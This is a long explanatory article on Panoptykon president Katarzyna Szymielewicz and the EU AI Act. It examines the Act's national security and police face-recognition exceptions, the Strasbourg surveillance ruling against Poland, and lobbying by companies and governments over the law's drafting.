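# Katarzyna Szymielewicz on the final EU AI Act and its implementation in Poland

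## Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon and the AI Act

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and digital-rights advocate. She is president of the Panoptykon Foundation, which she co-founded in 2009. The foundation, based in Warsaw, campaigns for limits on surveillance by states and companies. Since at least 2021 it has taken part in the debate over the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

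Szymielewicz studied law in Warsaw and development studies at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. According to UODO, the Polish data protection office, she once worked at the international law firm Clifford Chance, was vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, from 2012 to 2020, and joined Poland's Council for Digital Affairs in January 2024. The council advises the Polish government, according to *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a speaker profile from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). She held her seat on it while also criticising the government from outside.

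The Panoptykon Foundation's staff page, *Our team*, lists Szymielewicz as president and as director of advocacy and strategy. The page is undated, but Maximilian Henning's *No change has happened, absolutely none* (2024), an interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org, introduced her as "still president", and there is no public sign of a change since. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also lists her as a senior adviser.

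European AI Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon* describes how Panoptykon follows bills in Warsaw and Brussels, goes to court, works with journalists and runs educational projects. It is a small organisation; Szymielewicz told Henning that two lawyers, including her, worked on EU matters and two more on Polish ones. She named three "battles" they had chosen: control of the Polish secret services, enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act against the recommender systems of social platforms, and AI, which included monitoring how Poland implemented the AI Act.

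Much of the foundation's work concerns surveillance. It won a case against Poland at the European Court of Human Rights, after a wait that Szymielewicz put at seven years, and in November 2026 it published *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko*, an article on whether the American data company Palantir could spy on the Polish army. This probably explains why its criticism of the AI Act focuses so much on police, border guards and secret services.

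### The Act in outline

The AI Act regulates uses of AI more than the technology itself. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, divides AI systems into four levels of risk in its guide to the Act. The Act places most duties on "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and lighter duties on "deployers", the companies and public bodies that use it.

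At the top are prohibited practices. A school that pointed cameras at its pupils to read their moods from their faces would break the law, because the Act bans emotion recognition in education and at work. The other bans cover:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessment or prediction of the risk that an individual will commit a crime
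- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions
- systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. It can happen live ("real-time") or from recordings ("retrospective"), and the ban covers only live use by police. The Commission's guide puts a system that identifies a shoplifter from recordings one risk level lower, among the permitted but regulated uses.

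That lower level consists of high-risk systems, which are AI systems for uses that the Act lists as sensitive. They include systems that sort job applicants' CVs, score credit, mark exams, examine visa applications or help police evaluate evidence, as well as safety components in products such as lifts. Providers of these systems will have to assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documentation, give deployers clear information, and build in human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

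The next tier down covers systems subject only to transparency duties. People who chat with a customer-service bot should be told that it is a machine, and deepfakes need a visible label. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no rules for them. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU in this last group.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on them. Their providers have duties on transparency and copyright. If a model is so capable or widely used that it could pose "systemic" risks, its provider must also assess and mitigate them.

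Enforcement is divided the same way. In each country, a market surveillance authority checks AI systems, handles complaints and imposes fines. Poland's is the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission, or KRiBSI in Polish). The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Amendments in 2026 gave it more power over AI systems built on those models.

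Under Article 2(3), the national security exemption, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### From proposal to staged application

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated the text with the Commission in a trilogue, the EU's term for closed three-way talks. They reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. European Civic Forum's *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees* (2023), published six days later, complained that secrecy made the result hard to assess.

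eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* lists the main terms. The negotiators had agreed on most of the bans above, an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk tool in urgent situations, and a tougher regime for the most powerful models. Fines would reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for a banned practice. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as UODO's *Akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) reports. The Council followed on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

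Entry into force did not make the rules binding at once, because the legislators had staggered them up to August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act and delay the high-risk rules, in a bill known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and Council reached a deal on it in May 2026, and it became law on 27 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The timetable now looks like this:

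| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; deadline for older generative systems to mark their output |
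| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, credit, policing and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row matters for state surveillance. Operators of high-risk systems already in use when the rules start generally need to comply only if the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but not until August 2030. A high-risk tool that a Polish police force buys in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years before it has to meet the high-risk requirements.

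### What Panoptykon asked for before the deal

The most detailed account of what Panoptykon wanted is *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement that 114 civil society organisations (2021) addressed to the EU institutions and national governments on 30 November 2021. Panoptykon drafted it with nine other organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021) reproduces the full text, but its introduction gives 115 signatories rather than the statement's own figure of 114.

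The signatories set out nine goals. Their longest list concerned prohibitions. The Commission's draft would have banned only live remote biometric identification by police, with broad exceptions. The coalition wanted the ban to cover every user, public or private, and retrospective as well as live identification, and it wanted the exceptions deleted. It asked for new bans on:

- emotion recognition in general
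- biometric categorisation of people in public spaces or by protected traits
- systems that infer character or political and religious views from people's bodies
- predictive and profiling tools in policing and criminal justice
- profiling in immigration enforcement that restricts the right to seek asylum or makes migration procedures less fair

It also wanted the ban on social scoring to reach private companies.

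A second group of demands dealt with the organisations that use AI. The draft put nearly all duties on developers, and the signatories objected that much of the danger comes from how a buyer uses a system, which its developer cannot fully foresee. They proposed that every deployer of a high-risk system carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. The assessment would identify the groups affected and the effects on their rights, on accessibility for disabled people and on the environment.

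The result would go into a public EU database. The draft already provided for such a database but required only developers to register, so citizens could have learned that a product existed but not who was using it on whom. The coalition wanted an entry for each deployment, listing the developer, the user, the purpose, the people affected and the findings of the assessment. This is the most practical of the demands for a watchdog like Panoptykon, which could search the database instead of spending years requesting information.

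The draft also gave no rights to people affected by AI systems. The signatories asked for a right not to be subject to systems that break the law, a right to a clear explanation of decisions made with the help of AI, and a right to an effective remedy. They also wanted public-interest organisations to be able to lodge complaints with the national authority, and each complaint to trigger an investigation.

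The coalition also wanted the lists of high-risk and banned uses to be open to revision. Under the draft, the Commission could add high-risk uses only within eight fixed headings and could not extend the list of bans at all. The coalition wanted private standards bodies, which it described as opaque and dominated by industry, to decide only technical questions. It asked for an end to the exemption for the EU's own large-scale IT systems. The Commission foresaw between 1 and 25 full-time supervisory posts per member state, which the signatories called "clearly insufficient". Their other demands included accessibility for disabled people and disclosure of the energy and other resources that AI consumes.

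These demands are a fair measure of the final text, but they were an opening position in a negotiation, so a law can fall short of them and still improve on the draft. For example, the coalition asked for a general ban on emotion recognition, the draft contained no ban, and the legislators settled on a ban at work and in education.

The statement is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't address general-purpose models, which became a major issue only after the release of ChatGPT a year later, or an exemption for national security.

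### Whose words are on record

Organisations signed the 2021 statement, and it does not identify who wrote which passage. It is therefore good evidence of what Panoptykon was willing to endorse, but not of what Szymielewicz thought about any particular clause.

In August 2023, during the trilogue, Panoptykon also carried an article first published by Verfassungsblog as *One Act to Rule Them All* (2023). Panoptykon Foundation's *Publications* page lists it under Filip Konopczyński, not Szymielewicz. Its summary gives corporate influence and the secrecy of the trilogue as reasons to worry, and civil society's efforts as a reason for optimism.

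Szymielewicz herself has made few published comments on the finished law. The clearest come from her interview with Henning in the autumn of 2024. She called the EU's recent digital laws aimed at big technology companies "all really good" and was more worried about how they would work in practice. She said companies had used the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as an excuse for irritating practices that turned consumers against it. She feared the same would happen with the AI Act and hoped that much more guidance from the regulator would prevent it.

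Her doubts about the text itself concerned surveillance. Panoptykon was trying to collect examples of AI-assisted surveillance in the Polish administration, with almost no success. At Poland's eastern border, she said, anyone could see a fence with cameras, but she could not find out what technology was behind them, or whether the authorities were collecting biometric data or profiling migrants. She had hoped that the Act's public databases would provide this information. After the exemptions that Council and Parliament added towards the end of the trilogue, she said, "we are less sure of this happening".

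She mostly blamed the Council, whose exemptions in every trilogue were, she said, "always, always, always about national security", citing the AI Act as an example. She doubted that an EU definition of national security would stop this, but thought it worth trying. She believed Poland needed an independent body to hear citizens' complaints and investigate the secret services, because without one nobody would know whether the state was following European standards.

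## National security and police exceptions, checked against the Act's text

Panoptykon commented on the December 2023 deal in the Polish media. European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* lists four articles that carried its comments, including one in the daily *Rzeczpospolita* and one on the technology site Spider's Web. The Spider's Web headline mentions an expert without naming her. The remarks on security exceptions attributed to Szymielewicz by name come from a later interview, *No change has happened, absolutely none*, from autumn 2024. Her two complaints were that the Council had used national security to weaken the Act and that the exemptions might keep police and border systems out of the public databases.

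Coalitions went into much more detail. Jakubowska's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* lists Panoptykon as a member of Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance. After the deal, the campaign complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the Act would leave most such practices legal and merely set conditions for them.

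The fullest assessment is AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (3 April 2024), a scorecard in which a wider coalition compared the final text with its demands. Its eleven named contributors come from nine organisations. Panoptykon is not among them, so the verdicts are the coalition's and can't be attributed to Panoptykon or Szymielewicz. But they address many of the same issues as the 2021 statement that Panoptykon helped to draft, and they are specific enough to check against the Act's articles.

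### The national security exemption

In the scorecard, the coalition called Article 2(3) a "blanket exemption" and warned that governments could invoke it to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. Access Now had feared in *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* that states might exempt "any activity they deem relevant" to national security.

The word "exclusively" makes the adopted wording narrower than Access Now feared. The exception depends on the system's purpose, so a secret service is not exempt merely because it is a secret service. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds that the Act covers a system sold for both national security and law enforcement. If the police borrow a system built for the army and use it to solve burglaries, the Act covers that use.

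The coalition was right about the practical weakness, though. The Act doesn't define national security or set up a procedure for checking claims that a system is used exclusively for that purpose. The exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it also covers private contractors. A Polish agency that judged its own system exempt would not have to tell the market surveillance authority that the system existed.

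Szymielewicz's account of where the exemption came from also fits the drafting history. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems, and the Council added national security.

Governments defended the exemption by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. On that view, Article 2(3) only restates an existing limit on the EU's powers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) disagreed in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), published five days after the deal, arguing that a blanket exemption went beyond what the treaties and the EU's Court of Justice allow. The coalition later argued that national security could justify exceptions, but only case by case.

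The case law partly supports ECNL. *Privacy International* (2020) concerned British rules that made telecoms companies pass data to the intelligence agencies. The Court of Justice held that a state cannot avoid EU law simply by citing national security. But it left surveillance that a state carries out itself, without placing duties on companies, mainly to national law and human rights law. By analogy, the exemption is harder to defend for a firm that sells face recognition software to a secret service than for a service that builds and runs its own.

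Other laws still apply where the AI Act does not. An article on Verfassungsblog points out that AI systems completely escape EU data protection law only if they process no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. Data protection law has its own national security exclusion, but that is also limited. Member states can also regulate their own services more strictly. But Poland's AI bill, in a version that the Sejm printed in June 2026, excludes national security matters that involve the special services.

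### Live face recognition

Article 5(1)(h) bans live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the wording of the last two:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
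- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years

Paragraphs 2 to 7 add conditions. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete the data. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly totals.

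The coalition wrote in the scorecard that the Act "paves the way to legalise" live face recognition for the first time in the EU. This is only half right, because under Article 5(5) the exceptions have no effect in a country until its parliament writes them into national law, and the country may adopt only some of them or none. If Poland passes no such law, its police get no exceptions. But a government that wants the technology now has an EU-approved template for it, which is probably the point of the warning in EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that wide exceptions may "legitimise" these systems.

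The conditions for a targeted search limit whom the police may look for, but to find one wanted person in a station, the software still has to scan the face of everybody who walks past the camera.

### Recognition from recordings

The rules for recordings are much looser, and the coalition's criticism is strongest here. Article 26(10) of the Act sets conditions for police instead of a ban.

ECNL noted after the December deal that, according to Parliament's press release, police could use such systems only to search for people suspected of *serious* crimes. The adopted law does not include that limit. The condition in the European Commission's *Article 26* is a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence", whether or not it is serious. Svenja Hahn, a liberal German member of the European Parliament, said that changes after the deal allowed retrospective recognition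 without court approval, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*.

The Act's text partly supports Hahn's complaint. Article 26(10) requires police to get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, but an administrative authority can give it instead of a court, as long as a court can review the decision. Police also need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, and in many investigations that identification is the whole purpose of the search.

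The article does contain one firm limit, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 26(10)*. Police may never use these systems for untargeted searches. Each use must relate to an offence, criminal proceedings, a real threat that someone will commit an offence, or a particular missing person. The coalition objected that mere suspicion of any crime would satisfy this test, and that existing data protection law sets a higher threshold. The first claim matches the text, but the second is less certain because Article 26(10) leaves the data protection rules for police in force, and those allow biometric data to be processed only where strictly necessary.

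The distinction between live and recorded use therefore matters. Under the recital that draws it, reproduced by the Dresden data-protection consultancy DATUREX, live systems use "live" or "near-live" material, and police cannot avoid the stricter rules through minor delays. Retrospective systems compare faces only after a "significant delay". The recital doesn't define how long that is, so a comparison made after an hour could count as live or retrospective.

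### A demonstration in Warsaw

Suppose that police film a march through Warsaw, and a man in the crowd smashes a shop window.

The ban prevents officers from using live face recognition to follow the man through the crowd, because criminal damage is not on the Annex II list, however long the possible sentence. They might be allowed to use it if he were a murder suspect whom they expected to find at the march. They would still need approval from a court or independent authority and a Polish law that permits such searches, and the cameras would scan all the other marchers too.

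The next day, officers take a still of the man from the recording and compare it with a database of photographs. The Act permits this, and the first identification would not need authorisation under Article 26(10) because the footage shows him breaking the window. If the police then search other recordings to trace his movements, they need approval within 48 hours. They may not run the whole crowd through the software to list who attended.

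At present, however, Article 26(10) does not apply. It is one of the high-risk rules, which the 2026 amendments postponed to 2 December 2027 for fields including biometrics, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. For systems that the police already use by then, the rules may not apply until August 2030. Until they apply, the Act does not stop the police from compiling that list of marchers from recordings, so any prohibition has to come from data protection law or Polish law.

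In the third version, the Internal Security Agency (ABW) runs the same software on the same footage and cites national security. If national security is the exclusive purpose, none of these rules apply, including the ban on live use. If the agency also uses the system to help prosecute the man for the window, the purpose is no longer exclusive and the Act applies again. An outsider would struggle to find out which had happened. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), a guest article by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, names mass surveillance of protests among the risks of the exemptions.

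Hungary has turned a version of this example into law. In March 2025 its parliament allowed bans on Pride marches on child-protection grounds and let police identify participants with face recognition. Taking part in a banned march is a minor offence that carries a fine. Live recognition for that purpose would clearly break Article 5, whose prohibitions had taken effect the month before, because the offence is not in Annex II and its penalty is far below the required four-year sentence. National security would be a weak defence for a law that rests on protecting children. But if police photograph the march and match the faces later, the case depends on what counts as a significant delay, which is the Act's weakest boundary, and Article 26(10), which would fill the gap, does not yet apply.

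### Emotion recognition, categorisation and crime prediction

The coalition said in the scorecard that the Act prohibits emotion recognition and biometric categorisation at work and in education but allows police and migration authorities to use them. This is correct for emotion recognition. Employers may not use software to infer the emotions of staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but border guards may use similar software on asylum seekers, subject to the high-risk rules once they apply.

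The coalition was wrong about the scope of the ban on biometric categorisation. Article 5(1)(g) applies in every setting and forbids systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The text, reproduced in *Article 5*, then exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It's unclear whether the last phrase lets police categorise people in general or only sort images they already hold, so the coalition's worry about the police was reasonable.

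Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, but only if they do so solely from profiling or personality traits. A police force that adds another kind of evidence, such as a record of past arrests, can argue that the ban does not cover its system. The article also expressly allows software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation whose reaction the European AI & Society Fund collected, noted that the ban also leaves out systems that predict where crime will happen, which police across Europe already use. The final text confirms this, since the article covers only assessments of individuals.

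### Strasbourg on Polish surveillance

Most of the Act's safeguards against police misuse depend on national courts and authorities. On 28 May 2024, a week after the Council approved the Act, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Arrêt Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska et autres c. Pologne* on how well such safeguards worked in Poland. The five applicants were Szymielewicz, her Panoptykon colleague Wojciech Klicki, two women from the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and the lawyer Mikołaj Pietrzak.

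The judges unanimously found three violations of the right to private life, as European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024) sets out:

- **Secret surveillance by police and other services, such as wiretaps.** A court had to authorise it, but the law did not require that court to confirm a reasonable suspicion against the target. Nor did anyone have to inform the target afterwards, even when doing so could no longer harm the investigation.
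- **Retention of communications data.** Providers had to keep data on all their users for 12 months, and the services could access it at any time.
- **Surveillance under the Anti-Terrorism Act.** The head of the ABW could order it for three months without any independent review.

The applicants did not prove that anyone had spied on them, but the Court held that they didn't have to, because the mere existence of such laws, in a country without an effective way to complain, interfered with their rights.

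Panoptykon Foundation's *ECHR surveillance judgment Poland 2024* (2024) supports the criticism of the courts with figures. It reports that Polish police carried out 9,781 wiretaps in 2022, of which 1,308 produced evidence for criminal proceedings, and that courts approved as many as 99% of requests. The foundation blamed incentives, because a judge who refuses must write a justification, which the agency can appeal against, while approval is a formality. The figures don't prove that judges were careless, since a high approval rate could mean that police file only strong requests. The Court's finding about reasonable suspicion is better evidence because it concerns what the law required of judges rather than how often they approved requests.

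The ruling didn't concern AI, but it is directly relevant to Articles 5 and 26, because their authorisation rules work only as well as judges or officials apply them. For live recognition, the Act requires more than Polish wiretap law did, since the authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. It is unclear whether Polish courts would apply that test strictly. The ruling also covers the secret services, which are mostly outside the AI Act's scope.

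Szymielewicz complained in autumn 2024 that the government was not implementing the judgment. The Polish data protection authority, UODO, has since cited the judgment in letters to the government and objected that courts still give no reasons when they approve surveillance. She wanted people such as retired judges or former secret service officials, not a parliamentary committee, to run the independent oversight body she had called for. She thought even spyware such as Pegasus, which the previous Polish government had used, could be legal with appropriate safeguards.

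### Dates and the closed register

The coalition also criticized the Act's long transition periods. In the scorecard it pointed out that AI in the EU's large migration and police databases, such as Eurodac and the Schengen Information System, would not have to comply until 2030. Article 111, as adopted in 2024, confirms this by giving components in service before August 2027 until 31 December 2030 to comply. eucrim's *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties*, an article about a Statewatch report, overstates the delay by describing a full exemption "until at least 2031" for high-risk AI used by public authorities. For systems outside those databases the deadline is August 2030, and only older systems get that long.

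The 2026 amendments kept this grace period's deadline but moved the cutoff between old and new systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so authorities have 16 more months to buy systems that qualify. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for the amendments, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

Szymielewicz was right to doubt the public databases. Under Article 49(4), high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers and authorities also enter less information there than usual. As AlgorithmWatch noted, a provider that decides its system is not high-risk must normally explain why in the public database, but not if the system is for police or migration authorities.

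Panoptykon will still be able to use the public part of the register. If a Polish welfare office uses a high-risk system to assess benefit claims, that part should include an entry for it, with a summary of the impact assessment. Szymielewicz can read in the Act what border guards may lawfully do with the cameras on the eastern border, but to learn what they actually do, she will need a leak, a court case or a supervisor with access to the closed part.

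## Lobbying by industry and governments, judged from documents

Szymielewicz's known remarks on corporate power are general and don't address lobbying over the AI Act. In *Darmowa czekolada, playlista i raporty*, an article for Spider's Web, Grodecka and Pikuła (2024) quote her as saying that politicians, mainstream media and large platforms all work towards short-term goals, such as profits or the next election. She compared advocacy to a huge chessboard with many opponents. The journalists, not Szymielewicz, state that big technology companies got parts of the AI Act softened.

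The closest thing to a Panoptykon statement on lobbying is Filip Konopczyński's Verfassungsblog article, which the foundation also published. He wrote it as a warning four months before the deal, so he could not judge the result. He named Microsoft, Alphabet and OpenAI as the main players in the business campaign. In his account, they wanted to limit their liability and either weaken the rules on which systems count as high-risk or make them too complicated to work. He was just as worried about governments, which wanted a blanket exemption for national security.

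The drafts of the law help to test two of Szymielewicz's concerns: who decides whether a system is high-risk, and what the makers of general-purpose models must do.

### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Under the Commission's 2021 draft, a system intended for a listed use was automatically high-risk, so a company that sold software for screening job applicants could not argue that its product was exempt. In December 2022 the Council added an exception for systems whose output plays only a minor part in a decision. Parliament's version of June 2023 also let providers claim that their system posed no significant risk, but they had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. Konopczyński complained that companies would in effect police themselves and that authorities would have too little time.

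The final text dropped even the three-month check. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace human review
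- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that scores applicants on their personal traits is therefore always covered by the rules, but one that converts CVs into a uniform format may be exempt. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, documents the decision and registers the system, but needs nobody's approval. A market surveillance authority that disagrees can reclassify the system later, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

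In an internal paper, Parliament's legal service criticised the idea for the "high level of subjectivity left to companies". Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) quote the paper in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation for the journalists' network Investigate Europe.

It is less clear who asked for the exception. Moje Państwo Foundation's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, which presents an appeal by more than 100 organisations during the final negotiations, blames lobbying by Big Tech and other industry players. The drafts show that governments introduced the exception and that Parliament accepted a version of it, but not whether companies had persuaded either of them. The accusation is plausible because the exception clearly benefits companies, but it is unproven.

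### The dispute over general-purpose models

The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and the Council added some only at the end of 2022. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the work in Parliament, proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they could produce complex texts without human oversight. The conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities, as quoted in *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying. Parliament then settled on separate duties for "foundation models", with fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover. Konopczyński thought this treatment relatively favourable to the leading AI companies.

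In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributes this turnaround to intense lobbying and cites visits by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Business associations took a similar position. Their *Joint Association Letter on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) opposed a "multi-tiered approach", meaning stricter duties for some models than for others. The Polish employers' union ZPP published the letter after the deal, but it was written before.

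The visits prove that lobbyists had access, but the three governments also had their own motive. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies they hoped would compete with American ones.

The three governments lost on the main point, because the Act imposes binding duties in two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a higher ceiling than the one Konopczyński criticised.

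The Act also made concessions by letting providers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply and by exempting open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties. Companies then lobbied over the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, nearly 400 organisations could take part in the drafting, but model providers also got their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said this arrangement could count as a compromise, since the Act did not require the organisers to include civil society.

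### What governments asked for in private

The documents reveal much more about governments than about companies. Maggiore and colleagues analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and spoke to participants in the negotiations. They don't explain how they obtained the documents. The table compares the requests they report with the adopted text.

| Request | Governments named | Final text |
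| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt national security | France, later backed by Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria | Granted in Article 2(3) |
| Avoid wider bans that would bind the police, for example on emotion recognition | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia | Granted for emotion recognition |
| Let police search for suspected extremists by signs of belief or opinion, such as a badge | France | Probably granted, through an unclear exception for law enforcement |
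| Add crimes to the list that justifies live face recognition | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary | 16 kinds of crime, although several states had wanted dozens more |
| Exclude prisons and border zones from the ban on live recognition | Greece | Largely granted, in a recital |
| Avoid a complete ban on crime prediction | Spain, Ireland, Czechia, Finland | Granted; the ban is partial |

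The result of the Greek request is easy to overlook because it is in recital 19, not in the articles. The ban on live recognition covers only publicly accessible spaces, and the recital excludes prisons and border control from these. The ban would therefore not apply at a Polish border checkpoint. It is unclear how far "border control" extends beyond the checkpoint, for example to the fence whose cameras Szymielewicz asked about.

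These findings support her complaint that the Council weakened the Act in the name of national security. A participant from Parliament told the journalists that this fight was one of the toughest and that "we lost it". Poland is not among the governments named, but the article describes only some of the meetings, so this doesn't mean Poland objected.

The minutes show that ambassadors wanted these exceptions for their police and border guards, so it would be wrong to count them as victories for industry. Commercial arguments also came up. On 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights played no role. But this was a government speaking about companies. Company lobbyists do not attend these meetings, so the minutes can't rule out that some had lobbied the ministries at home.

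### What the spending figures measure

Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology sector's annual spending on EU lobbying at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, a 16% increase that came mostly from the largest companies. The latest total is €151 million, according to the company blog Cierra, which summarises the observatory's recent work. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, puts the 2025 EU lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million.

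The observatory's totals come from the EU Transparency Register, in which companies and associations declare their own yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range. The totals cover lobbying on every EU law that concerns the sector, so the amount spent on the AI Act can't be separated out. They also largely leave out lobbying of national governments, which is a serious gap here because the dispute over general-purpose models depended on decisions in Paris, Berlin and Rome.

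Even a precise figure for lobbying spending would not prove influence. Companies spend more when a law threatens them, so high spending can be a sign that they are losing. Between 2021 and 2023, lobbying budgets grew and the Act gained duties for general-purpose models that were not in the first draft. Money does reliably buy companies a presence among policymakers. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which had about 14 staff, told Grodecka and Pikuła that politicians' lists of meetings contain almost no NGOs or academics.

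Comparing companies' requests with the text is a better method. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) does this for the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals. A match may mean that the Commission listened to the companies or that it reached the same view on its own.

### Industry's case

Some of the complaints are good. In 2023, more than 150 representatives of European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, signed an open letter against the Act, which Verfassungsblog summarises as an objection to rules that stifle innovation. Polish businesses were more specific in gov.pl's *Tabela uwag*, the government's table of comments on the Digital Omnibus on AI.

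The e-commerce chamber e-izba objected to having to measure the computing power used to adapt an existing model, saying this was impossible to do reliably. POLMED, which represents medical device makers, pointed out that its members must satisfy both the AI Act and EU medical device rules, but nobody yet knew which bodies would certify products under both. It feared that devices would disappear from the market. AI Chamber, another business group, argued that small companies must pay lawyers just to find out whether an idea is legal.

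The complaint about missing guidance is the strongest. An analysis in Verfassungsblog (September 2026) noted that the European standards bodies were still working on the technical standards. The standards also have to fit healthcare, policing and education, and a standard that works for one may mean little for another.

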